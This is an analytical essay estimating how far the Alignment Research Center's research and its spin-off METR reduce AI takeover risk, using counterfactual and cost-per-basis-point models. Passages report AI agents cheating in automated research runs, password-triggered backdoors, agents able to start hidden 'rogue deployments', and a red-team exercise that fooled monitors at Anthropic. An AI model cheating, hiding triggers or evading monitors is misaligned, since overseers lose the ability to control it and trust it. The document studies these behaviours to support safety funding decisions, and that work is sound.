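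Some reported figures are much higher than 29%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a similar figure for the next three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. Both figures are conditional on developers behaving recklessly, so neither is an estimate of the overall risk. Removing 53% of a 50% risk would be worth 26.5 points, but reckless developers would be unlikely to adopt ARC's method.

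The value of success depends on the takeover risk in the futures where ARC succeeds, which may be below average. Nearly all of ARC's successes will come in futures where very capable AI arrives in 2029 or later. If takeover is 15% likely in those futures and 30% likely when such AI arrives earlier, success would remove 53% of a risk of about 15%, or roughly 8 percentage points.

### Whether developers would use it

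ARC does not build frontier AI systems, so its method would reduce takeover risk only if the companies that do build them adopted it. The amount of computation it requires could be an obstacle. If explaining a model took as much computation as training it, a developer with a fixed amount of computation could use only half of it for training. A company struggling to keep up with its competitors might be less willing to accept that than one with a comfortable lead.

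Poor security would also make adoption harder. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Until then, if a developer slowed down to apply a new safety method, a rival could steal its models or techniques and race ahead.

Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit and on its safety committee, which could help ARC's method get serious attention at OpenAI. But he admits that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now. His board seat doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will accept a costly change, and it gives him no influence over rivals.

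If adoption were wide enough to deliver 70% of the possible benefit, success would be worth about 7.4 points instead of 10.6. The share of developers who would have to use the method could be higher or lower than 70%. If a single uncontrolled system is enough for a takeover, adoption would have to be nearly universal. But if well-aligned systems can contain a badly aligned one, adoption by the leading two or three companies would provide most of the benefit.

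### What would have happened anyway

ARC's counterfactual impact is how much its work raises the chance that somebody reaches ARC's main goal in time. This is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the chance if ARC does its work and p₀ is the chance if it does not.

Suppose ARC reaches the goal in 10 of 100 possible futures, and other teams or AI systems would reach it without ARC in 8. ARC also succeeds in 6 of those 8, so somebody reaches the goal in 12 futures with ARC (10 + 8 − 6) and in 8 without it. This makes p₁ 12% and p₀ 8%, so ARC adds only 4 percentage points to the chance of success. If success lowers takeover risk by 7.4 points, ARC's work on its main goal lowers it by about 0.3 points (4% × 7.4).

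This example deliberately assumes a large overlap because both efforts depend on whether people can find explanations of neural networks with a feasible amount of work. If ARC succeeds, the problem was probably easier than it looked, and others would have had a good chance of solving it too. If the two efforts were independent, both would succeed in only 0.8% of futures (10% × 8%), and ARC would add 9.2 percentage points.

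Multiplying ARC's own 10% chance of success by the average value of a success gives the same answer. In four out of ten successes, nobody else would have reached the goal, and ARC lowers the risk by 7.4 percentage points. In the other six, it adds nothing. The average is about 3 points, and 10% of that is 0.3 points.

Without the discounts for adoption and replacement, the main goal alone would be worth 10% of 10.6 points, or more than one point. That is over twice the 0.4 points Christiano gives for all of ARC's work. He presumably has similar discounts in mind, or thinks success would remove less of the risk.

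ARC may deserve some credit even in the six futures where others would have succeeded, because it might succeed sooner. Suppose it finishes two years earlier than anyone else would, and 6 of the 20 points of takeover risk fall within those two years. Removing 53% of that risk is worth 3.2 points, before allowing for incomplete adoption. An earlier result could be especially valuable if existing methods broke down, because Christiano expects people would then have months or years to find an alternative, not decades.

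### Could AI systems do the work instead?

AI systems may be the most likely replacement for ARC. Patel describes the hope in Christiano's November interview as AI systems solving alignment themselves during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. If they were very likely to manage this safely and in time, p₀ would be high and there would be little reason to fund ARC's main goal.

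AI agents are already good at some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave them ten measurable problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on small language models and built on one another's results. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking about six hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

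This comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents were also caught cheating in 2.4% of their runs, which were excluded. Even so, the gap between $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person is very large, and AI seems likely to do much of this kind of work soon.

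The agents in that experiment could use benchmarks to check whether a method worked, but ARC mostly does conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that this kind of research is harder to automate because it has no equally clear measure of progress. Some of ARC's problems do have clear answers. For example, OpenAI's model refuted one of ARC's conjectures. But deciding which conjectures matter, or whether an estimator is really mechanistic, still takes judgement.

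AI systems might also produce a convincing solution that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if the systems are not deliberately sabotaging the research. If developers train AI researchers to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scientists. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but in alignment a developer might deploy a dangerous system first. ARC faces some of this risk too, since its researchers already use AI extensively.

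Christiano expects AI to help a lot, but not enough to make earlier work irrelevant. He thinks that if existing methods broke down, the situation would be chaotic and immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. People might also struggle to understand an unfamiliar AI-generated solution quickly enough to trust it. He doubts that watching existing methods fail would teach researchers much they could not work out in advance. This is a plausible case for starting now, but weaker for any part of the work that a computer can check.

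Better AI can therefore make ARC more likely to succeed while making it less important. If p₁ rose from 12% to 30% and p₀ from 8% to 27%, success would be far more likely, but ARC's contribution would fall from 4 percentage points to 3.

### Sharing credit between teams

When several teams contribute, their counterfactual credit may not add up to the total reduction in risk. Suppose two teams are each certain to find a result that would lower takeover risk by 10 percentage points. Either could stop work without changing the outcome, so neither gets any credit. Now suppose only one team can find the method and only the other can make it run on large models. The result is worthless without both, so each gets credit for all 10 points, for a total of 20.

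Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoid this problem. A team's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the teams join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If either team could find the result alone, whichever joins first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each averages 5. If the result requires both teams, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each again averages 5.

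| | Counterfactual credit | Total | Shapley values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either team could find the result alone | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| The result requires both teams | 10 and 10 | 20 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

In the earlier example, ARC would succeed in 10 futures by itself, everyone else would succeed in 8 without ARC, and together they would succeed in 12. ARC adds 10 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. Everyone else adds 8 if they join first and 2 if they join second, so their Shapley value is 5.

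A donor deciding whether to fund ARC should use the 4, because that is the difference ARC makes if everyone else carries on. Using the 7 would mean paying for successes that would have happened anyway. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, or for noticing when separate donors need to talk to each other. If two donors each fund one of the teams in the top row of the table, both could correctly conclude that their own team adds nothing. If both then withdrew, they would lose all 10 points. By coordinating, they could keep one team and spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

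## Smaller paths to impact, and adding all the paths together

ARC could miss its main goal and still lower takeover risk. Christiano includes "other smaller paths to impact" in his estimate of a couple of percent but does not list them. Five possible paths can be inferred from ARC's publications and past projects: partial technical results, concepts that other researchers adopt, people who learn the work at ARC, a public contest, and organisations that start inside ARC and then leave. ARC's work could also do harm, which has to be subtracted from the total.

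### Partial results and adopted concepts

A better way to estimate rare failures would be useful long before ARC could explain a whole language model. Neyman and colleagues describe a training scheme that could use one. A developer builds a detector that judges whether a model's output is catastrophic, perhaps by having several language models investigate it. One process searches for the situations in which the detector goes off most often, while another adjusts the model so that the detector goes off less often. Both require an estimate of how often the detector would go off, which sampling can't provide when failures are very rare. A mechanistic estimate that was ten times too high would fall short of ARC's standard, but if the error was about the same for every version of the model, the developer could still pick the safest one.

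ARC tested an early method of this kind on small language models. The method estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but no better than red-teaming, in which researchers search for inputs that produce the bad output. Red-teaming would fail, however, if a model misbehaved only when its input contained a particular password, which the model stored in such a scrambled form that no feasible search would find it. A mechanistic method could detect that the model checks for a password and estimate how often an input would pass the check. Partial results would therefore help most against models whose triggers are hard to find, and nobody knows how common those will be.

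ARC's more recent results are further from practical use. Hilton and colleagues strictly beat sampling on problems such as finding the fraction of possible answers that satisfy a random logic formula, and calculating how the outputs of a chain of linear operations vary together. No developer needs either result to check a language model, though they may help other researchers build estimators. Despite the counterexample, ARC still finds that "strictly beats sampling" is sometimes a helpful target to give AI systems.

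Other researchers have adopted ARC's concepts more than its algorithms. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it believes rather than what it predicts a person would believe. The two differ whenever something has fooled the person. If a burglar puts a photograph in front of a security camera, a system that knows about the photograph should mention it. But a system trained on the judgements of people watching the screen could learn to report that nothing is wrong. By 2026 Chen and colleagues could cite the problem, without explaining it, as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise.

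A citation like this shows that the concept has spread, but it is only weak evidence that the concept has lowered any risk. ARC itself no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report. Still, researchers who know the problem can notice sooner when a proposed training method would reward a model for telling people what they already think. One critic who examined ARC's agenda in detail saw no strong evidence that ARC's style of explanation could support everything ARC wants to build on it. The critic did think that several of ARC's ideas, such as flagging unusual behaviour in a network before anyone can explain it, would be useful to other people trying to understand neural networks. This is some reason to expect this path to have an impact even if ARC fails at its main goal.

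### People and the public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) trains more people than it employs. Eric Neyman first came as an intern in 2022 and now writes some of its main papers. Nine people signed the December 2026 note on the refuted conjecture, almost twice the number of full-time researchers, and they thanked many visitors. ARC also credits visitors and outside collaborators on its blog for other work. Some of these people will take what they learned to AI companies, universities or governments.

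ARC deserves only part of the credit for what they do there. Anyone able enough to work at ARC could probably have learned alignment research elsewhere, so ARC's contribution is whatever they do better or sooner because they were at ARC. ARC also deserves only part of the credit for Christiano's personal influence. He made his name partly at OpenAI, before he founded ARC, and would keep much of that influence if ARC closed.

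ARC opened the contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in May 2026 with AIcrowd, which hosts research competitions. Contestants write a program that reads the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs, using a fixed amount of computation. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it wanted better algorithms than its own, which break down in deep networks. It also wanted to learn how far contestants could get by leaving much of the work to AI models, because some of its core problems now have scores that a model can try to improve.

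The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, although ARC had been confident that the best possible algorithms would be mechanistic. The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This is sensible if the aim is to develop those methods, but it means that a win for them in Phase 2 would be weaker evidence that they are better in general.

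The second phase seems to have produced progress. One team started from ARC's published method and reached an error score roughly a hundred times lower than those of ARC's example programs. The two phases offer $150,000 in prizes in total, which is cheap if several entries are that good. AIcrowd also lists a $20,000 prize for the entry that most advances ARC's agenda, so ARC is paying for usable ideas as well as high scores. The contest lowers takeover risk only by producing technical results and skilled people, so counting it as a separate benefit would count those twice.

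### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes ran ARC Evals, the project that became METR. Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a prominent grant-maker, were advisers. An early home page that METR has kept online describes a small team of employees and contractors that was "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC. The team was still considering whether to set safety standards for AI companies.

On 19 September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it planned to become independent of ARC. A week later it described responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models can do particular dangerous things. On 4 December it took the name METR and announced that it was becoming a separate non-profit. By February 2025 at least eight companies had published safety policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR says that many developers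 have built their policies on its early prototype.

In 2026 METR is studying whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It has more than 20 technical staff, compared with ARC's five researchers, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May, it had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

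METR also tests the companies' defences. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR noted that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning. In October METR reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after a similar exercise run jointly with Redwood Research.

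None of this makes a model safe unless a company or government acts on it. But companies have already changed their policies and given METR access to their systems, while ARC cannot yet explain even very small trained networks to its own standard. So far, METR has probably done more to reduce takeover risk than ARC's theoretical research has. A funder who judged ARC in 2022 only by its main agenda would have missed the work that became METR, which may turn out to be the most valuable thing ARC ever did.

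This success should raise Christiano's estimate less than it might seem to. He was estimating the effect of ARC's work over the next few years, and METR already exists, so only future spin-offs count. ARC might also have made only a modest difference to METR. In 2023 the charity Giving What We Can reported that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had recommended a $220,000 grant to ARC Evals after examining its strategy and track record, and that the project could make good use of millions more. Given this interest from donors, Barnes could probably have found another organisation to host the project, though perhaps later and without Christiano's help.

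### How the work could raise the risk

Safety research can speed up the development of dangerous AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says in *Research Projects* that it does not pursue research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general. It can be hard to tell in advance which research will do that. Christiano's early work on human preferences helped make language models do what people asked, which also made them much better products and gave companies more reason to build larger ones. Warnings about AI risk can also speed up development. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of early worry about AI risk was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI.

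A commenter on Christiano's August post made a similar argument about ARC, saying that someone who found a greatly compressed account of how an AI system performs a cognitive task could probably build a system that performs it more efficiently. This is a serious concern for short explanations that engineers can read, but ARC's would be huge and unreadable, and so harder to exploit. A method for detecting structure during training might still show developers how to train faster. However, ARC would have to be close to its main goal to have such a method, so this harm mostly belongs in the estimate of the value of success, not in the smaller paths.

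False reassurance is a larger worry for partial results. A partial explanation could miss the mechanism that matters, making the estimate wrong by an enormous factor. For the imaginary detector with three one-in-a-million conditions, multiplying the probabilities gives one in a billion billion. But if a single hidden cause produces all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. A developer that trusted the lower figure might release a model it would otherwise hold back. Researchers also have career reasons to speak well of their own methods and possible employers, so flattering errors may go uncorrected for longer than alarming ones.

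ARC may also draw talented people away from better work. Christiano expects it to grow quickly, and anyone who could contribute there could probably contribute to monitoring, security or evaluation instead. For illustration, if five researchers would each have removed 0.1% of takeover risk in their next-best jobs, that 0.5% reduction is lost when they work at ARC, and a gross benefit of 2% becomes a net benefit of 1.5%. Christiano writes that the various effects "net out" to a couple of percent, but he does not say whether he has subtracted what his staff would have done elsewhere.

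### Putting a number on the smaller paths

The table builds up a total of 0.4% from separate guesses. All the numbers are illustrative, and each percentage in the last column is a share of the original takeover risk.

| Path | Assumption | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial results, including those from the contest | 15% chance of a tool that developers use and that removes 1% of the risk | 0.15% |
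| Concepts | 5% chance of an idea that changes what developers do and removes 1% | 0.05% |
| Trained people | Ten people who each remove 0.01% more than they would have without ARC | 0.10% |
| Spin-offs | 10% chance of another METR that removes 3%, half of which would have happened anyway | 0.15% |
| False reassurance | 0.5% chance of a convincing but faulty method that raises the risk by a tenth | −0.05% |
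| Total | | 0.40% |

With a starting risk of 20%, the total relative reduction of 0.4% lowers the risk by 0.08 percentage points. This total is fragile, because if the chance of a convincing but faulty method were 4.5%, the harm would cancel everything else in the table. The table also leaves out the harm from drawing talent away from other work, which could outweigh the 0.4% reduction by itself.

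The guess about spin-offs is probably the least reliable, because it extrapolates from one organisation. ARC has produced one spin-off, METR, in five years, which might suggest a higher chance than 10%. But Barnes started METR when very few people were testing models for dangerous abilities, and a new group would now have much more competition.

### The full calculation

The formula needs four inputs:

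relative reduction = (p₁ − p₀) × f + s

As before, p₁ is the chance that somebody reaches ARC's main goal in time with ARC's work, and p₀ is the chance without it. Success would remove a share f of takeover risk, and the smaller paths remove a share s, after subtracting any harm.

If p₁ is 10%, p₀ is 7%, f is 53% and s is 0.4%, then:

(10% − 7%) × 53% + 0.4% = 1.59% + 0.4% ≈ 2%

Takeover risk falls from 20% to 19.6%, as in Christiano's example. Of the inputs, only the 10% is Christiano's, and he gave it as the chance that ARC itself succeeds. Using it for p₁ assumes that nobody else reaches the goal if ARC fails. The 53% comes from the earlier illustrative split between futures where existing methods keep working and futures where they break down. The other two inputs are also illustrative.

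Very different beliefs can lead to the same 2%.

| | Original inputs | ARC is harder to replace | Smaller paths matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| p₀ | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| f | 53% | 37% | 50% |
| s | 0.4% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| From the main goal | 1.59% | 1.85% | 0.5% |
| Total | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Total if the main goal proves impossible | 0.4% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The middle column describes someone who thinks few others would find ARC's method but that only some developers would use it. The 37% is 53% multiplied by the 70% allowance for incomplete adoption. The right-hand column describes someone who expects AI systems to solve the main problem anyway and values ARC mostly for its people and spin-offs. The last row is calculated on the assumption that the smaller paths would be unaffected if the main goal were found to be impossible. All three people would give ARC the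 same score today, but a proof that explaining large networks is infeasible would reduce the middle person's estimate by over 90% and the right-hand person's by only a quarter.

The formula also gives a ceiling for the main goal. If nobody else could reach it (p₀ = 0) and success removed all takeover risk (f = 100%), a 10% chance of success would cut the risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%. Christiano's total is a fifth of that ceiling, so it is already five times smaller than the 10% chance of success might suggest. With the original inputs, nobody else would have reached the goal in three out of ten of ARC's successes, and each of those removes 53% of the risk. The main goal therefore contributes 16% of the ceiling, and the smaller paths bring the total to 20%.

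Critics of the estimate can easily apply this discount twice. They might object that other people could solve the problem, or that success would not end all danger, but the 2% may already account for these points. The objections lower the total only if the discount should be more than fivefold.

### When adding gives the wrong answer

Adding the two parts is exactly right if the paths prevent different takeovers. For example, better explanations might stop a model that hides its intentions, while a spin-off might persuade a careless company to improve its security. But both paths might act on the same danger. They would then prevent some of the same takeovers, and the sum would count those twice.

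The usual correction is to multiply the shares of the risk that each path leaves. If one project removes half of a 20% risk, 10% remains. A second project that removes half of the remainder brings this down to 5%. Together they remove 75% of the original risk, whereas adding the two halves would give 100%. If two paths remove shares a and b, their combined reduction is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which equals a + b − ab. The ab term is tiny when both shares are small.

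| How the paths overlap | 1.59% and 0.4% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| They prevent different takeovers, so add | 1.99% | 100% |
| Each removes its share of whatever remains, so multiply | 1.98% | 75% |
| They prevent the same takeovers, so take the larger | 1.59% | 50% |

For ARC, the choice between adding and multiplying changes takeover risk by about a thousandth of a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. For the two larger projects, it determines whether the risk disappears or stays at 5%. Complete overlap (the bottom row) matters even when the numbers are small. If the smaller paths helped only in futures where ARC's main goal would have prevented the takeover anyway, s should be zero. That is unlikely here, since the main goal probably won't be reached.

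Another problem arises when the smaller paths help mainly if the ambitious one fails. For example, nobody would need a rough tool for estimating rare failures once ARC had a full explanation. A forecaster should then estimate the risk reduction in each case and weight it by that case's probability. If the smaller paths remove 0.4% of the risk in the 90% of futures where nobody reaches the main goal, and nothing in the other 10%, they remove 0.36% on average. The total reduction falls from 1.99% to 1.95%, and takeover risk becomes 19.61% instead of 19.60%.

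The same mistake is serious for a project with large effects. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of reaching a goal that removes 80% of takeover risk, and has by-products that remove 50% of the risk but only if the goal is missed. Simple addition gives 40% + 50% = 90%, which would cut a 20% risk to 2%. Taking the cases separately gives (0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 65%, which leaves a risk of 7%. Forecasters need the second method when they estimate the effect of the whole alignment field, or of a programme that might solve most of the problem. For one organisation with ARC's numbers, they would do better to spend the time estimating p₀.

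### How the total responds to its inputs

Most of the uncertainty is in the difference between p₁ and p₀. Each row below changes one part of the original calculation and keeps the others the same.

| Change | From the main goal | From smaller paths | Total | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59% | 0.40% | 1.99% | 19.60% |
| ARC adds 0.3 points to the chance of success instead of 3 | 0.16% | 0.40% | 0.56% | 19.89% |
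| Only 70% of the benefit of success arrives | 1.11% | 0.40% | 1.51% | 19.70% |
| Smaller paths are worth a tenth as much | 1.59% | 0.04% | 1.63% | 19.67% |
| Smaller paths do 0.4% of net harm | 1.59% | −0.40% | 1.19% | 19.76% |

If ARC's counterfactual gain in the chance of success is a tenth as large, the total falls to about 0.56%. The smaller paths then make up about 70% of the total, up from 20%. ARC would still do some good, but mostly through its tools, people and spin-offs.

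A funder could arrive at a gain as small as 0.3 points in at least two ways. They could accept Christiano's 10% but believe that AI systems or other teams would reach the goal in nearly all the same futures, which makes p₀ 9.7%. Or they could think, as Matolcsi does, that the agenda has very little chance. If p₁ is 1% and p₀ is 0.7%, the gain is also 0.3 points. Both views are defensible, and a funder who holds either should study the smaller paths much more closely than Christiano's short mention of them suggests.

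By contrast, no plausible change to the smaller paths would lower the estimate as much. Even if their net effect were harmful, and as large as their benefit in the original calculation, ARC's total would still be well over 1%. The 0.4% figure is very uncertain, but it hardly matters for someone who broadly shares Christiano's view of the main goal.

### Would someone pursue the by-products directly?

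A funder who doubts the main goal might still support ARC for its by-products, but should first check whether another project could produce them more cheaply. For example, they could pay for a training programme to get more alignment researchers. For better estimates of rare failures in today's models, ARC's own evidence from small language models suggests that red-teaming would work at least as well. A search for complete explanations of neural networks is unlikely to be the best way to get either.

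METR fits this argument even though it came out of ARC, because it was not a by-product of ARC's theoretical research. Barnes's team worked largely apart from the theorists and directly on testing models, and donors supported it for that work. METR's success is a good reason to fund capable people who want to start something new, but a much weaker reason to fund research on mechanistic explanations. It may also be a reason to value organisations that let such people pursue their own projects.

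The argument has limits, because nobody can pay for a concept before anyone has thought of it. Christiano and his colleagues arrived at the problem of eliciting latent knowledge through ARC's usual search for ways a training method could fail, and a grant for "useful concepts" would probably not have produced it. Ambitious problems may also attract mathematicians who would never apply to a training programme. These are reasons to give ARC more credit for by-products that are hard to specify in advance than for those somebody could commission.

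A comparison between ARC and an illustrative rival shows how much by-products should affect a decision. The rival has the same budget but produces tools and trained people directly, and it removes 0.8% of takeover risk, twice as much as ARC's smaller paths. ARC is the better choice on the original inputs, which give it a total of 2%, but the worse choice if its total is 0.56%. The by-products change the answer only when ARC's main goal is worth between 0.4% and 0.8%, because below that range the rival is better even if they are counted, and above it ARC is better even if they are not. If success removes 53% of the risk, ARC is in that range when it adds between about 0.75 and 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

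## Checking the estimate against the whole field, and correcting for optimism

The calculation so far works from the bottom up, combining guesses about ARC's own work into a 2% cut in takeover risk. To make a top-down estimate, the forecaster judges how much the whole field of AI safety lowers the risk, then what share of that reduction ARC could plausibly account for. The two methods use different guesses, so a large gap between their answers suggests that some of the guesses are badly wrong.

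Many people find questions about the whole field easier to answer than questions about one researcher. A single researcher might have a one-in-10,000 or a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and few people have an intuition for the difference. But someone who follows AI may well have a view on whether doubling the number of safety researchers would prevent a hundredth of takeovers or a tenth. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover risk is 20%, the field has 2,000 people, and doubling it would prevent a tenth of takeovers. The 2,000 newcomers would together reduce the risk by two percentage points, or 10 microdooms each.

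### The microdoom model

A simple model from 2023 adds diminishing returns. It supposes that a field of 100,000 people would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no field at all, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. Each doubling then helps about as much as the one before, although it takes twice as many people. A formula with this shape, for a field of N workers, is:

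reduction = 20 points × ln(1 + N) / ln(1 + 100,000)

The bottom of the fraction is about 11.5. Going from 350 workers to 351 raises the top by about 0.00285, so one more worker removes 20 × 0.00285 / 11.5 ≈ 0.0049 percentage points, or 49 microdooms.

The field has grown a lot since then. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. Some informal counts now come closer to 2,000. The same formula gives these results:

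| Workers | Total reduction | Average per worker | Added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 10.2 points | 291 microdooms | 49 microdooms |
| 1,100 | 12.2 points | 111 microdooms | 16 microdooms |
| 2,000 | 13.2 points | 66 microdooms | 9 microdooms |

The estimate depends little on the assumed size of the ideal field. If it were 10 million people instead of 100,000, one more worker in a field of 2,000 would still remove about 6 microdooms. The 20 points matter much more, because halving them halves every number in the table. Under the model, the first 350 workers achieve half of everything that 100,000 could, which is a very generous assumption about the earliest workers.

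In Christiano's example, ARC reduces the risk by 4,000 microdooms, or 800 per researcher if divided among five. That is about 12 times the average per person in a field of 2,000, and about 90 times the reduction from adding one more worker.

The 2023 model also has a version in which impact is very unequal. In this version, the field's 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The median worker removes 31 microdooms, and someone at the 90th percentile removes 269, which is still below the average of 286.

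This makes ARC's figure look less strange. If 2,000 people had achieved the same 10 points, the average would be 50 microdooms, and the average within the top tenth would be 450. A figure of 800 each would then be less than twice the top tenth's average. However, the 90% is an assumption, and nobody has measured how unevenly impact on takeover risk is distributed.

### Counting by doublings

Another model counts effort instead of people, and measures the benefit as a relative reduction. It assumes that each doubling of the field's cumulative quality-adjusted effort removes 5–10% of the risk. Hazem (2026) admits in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* that nobody has measured this figure, and the field's total effect depends almost entirely on it.

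An organisation that adds 1% to the field's total effort so far provides about 0.0144 of a doubling (log₂ 1.01). If the benefit builds up evenly over the doubling, the organisation removes between 0.07% and 0.14% of the risk. To remove 2%, it would have to be 14 to 28 times as productive as the field's average.

Whether ARC will add 1% to the AI safety work done so far depends on how much it grows. Judging by the headcounts, people have done very roughly 5,000 person-years of that work. Adding 1% would take 50 person-years, or about 17 researchers working for three years. Such growth is possible, since *Returning to ARC* says ARC will probably grow rapidly. But if it stays at five researchers, it will add only 15 person-years, or 0.3%. A 2% reduction in risk would then require it to be 46 to 93 times as productive as average.

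ARC's 2% is also strikingly large compared with what the whole field would achieve. If 2,000 people work for the next three years, they will add 6,000 person-years to the existing 5,000, for a total of 11,000. That is 1.14 doublings, which would remove about 6–11% of the risk. ARC would account for 18–35% of that reduction with less than 1% of the people.

The model already assumes that the whole field reduces risk substantially, which weakens the objection that its estimate for ARC is too low because its estimate for the field is too low. A thousandfold increase in effort is ten doublings, and if each doubling removes 5–10% of the remaining risk, ten would remove 40–65% of the original risk. If the field has achieved less than that, ARC would have to be even more exceptional to reach 2%.

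### What could make one organisation so productive

Hazem cites a study of Norwegian universities in which about 20% of the tenured staff wrote half of the publications. That makes them two and a half times as productive as average, far less than 14 times. But publication counts are a poor measure of impact, because one good idea can matter more than a hundred ordinary papers. Christiano's early work on training from human preferences was such an idea. It is evidence that he can produce unusually influential research, but weaker evidence that he will do so again on a different and harder problem.

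The field's average may also be low because much of its work does little to reduce takeover risk. Nearly half of the people counted in 2025 did non-technical work, and a lot of technical work makes current products safer without doing much about takeover. If only a tenth of the field's effort had any effect on takeover risk, that tenth would be ten times as productive as the overall average, and ARC would have to be only 1.4 to 2.8 times as good as the rest of that tenth. This is probably the strongest reason to find the 2% believable, although one tenth is only an illustrative figure.

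Christiano emphasises neglect. He thinks the safety community undervalues ambitious theoretical work, and that most other approaches are highly correlated. If so, the hundredth person working on monitoring may add less than the sixth person looking for mechanistic explanations. This argument is reasonable, but people may neglect an approach because they looked at it and thought it wouldn't work, as Matolcsi did.

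Hazem's sources list 113 organisations in the field. If each removed 2% of the risk the others had left, only about 10% of the original risk would remain (0.98¹¹³ ≈ 0.10). Hardly anybody believes the field is about to do that, so claims like ARC's can be true for only a few organisations. Christiano would agree, since he says that very few other options compete with ARC. But a funder who hears the same claim from twenty organisations knows that most of them are wrong.

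A factor of 14 therefore seems possible for an organisation with an unusually good founder and a neglected approach, in a field where much of the work has other aims. A factor of 90 would be much harder to defend. The 2% is more plausible for a larger ARC than for five people working alone.

### What a basis point costs

Calculating an organisation's cost per unit of effect makes it easier to compare ARC with organisations of other sizes. ARC's tax filings, as summarised in Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, show expenses of about $9.1 million in 2024 and $6.3 million in 2023. Neither figure is a good guide to the cost of its current research. According to Cause IQ, ARC had 28 employees in 2023, probably including the team that became METR. About half of the 2024 spending was a grant of $4,553,935 to METR, which Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* describes as a programme spin-off.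 Excluding that grant, ARC spent about $4.5 million in 2024.

Christiano's estimate covers ARC's work "over the next few years". If that means three years at $4.5 million a year, the total cost is $13.5 million. A reduction of 0.4 percentage points is 40 basis points, so each basis point would cost about $340,000. If ARC's spending grew to $15 million a year and the reduction stayed the same, each basis point would cost about $1.1 million.

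Both prices leave out costs that ARC does not pay. Its researchers could earn much more at AI companies, so they are in effect donating the difference. If five researchers each give up $1 million a year, the true cost over three years is $28.5 million, or about $710,000 per basis point. Counting visitors paid by other organisations and computing that companies provide for free would raise the cost further.

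Nuño Sempere wrote *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* several years before he published it in July 2026, so its budgets and headcounts are out of date. It is still useful because it shows the calculation behind each price.

| | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| ARC, at its 2024 spending | $0.34 million |
| ARC, if it spends $15 million a year | $1.1 million |
| Price at which a funder should be eager to pay | about $5.4 million |
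| Technical AI safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, median $26.7 million |
| Price that suggests gross inefficiency | about $3 billion |

To get the $5.4 million, Sempere assumed that funders had $3–15 billion for reducing existential risk, and that the risk was 7–30%. Spending all the money to remove all the risk would be a good outcome. At the midpoints of those ranges, that means spending $9 billion to remove 18.5 percentage points of risk, or $4.9 million per basis point. Reducing risk for less than this leaves money for other projects. The price rises if funders have more money, so new donors have probably raised it since he did the calculation.

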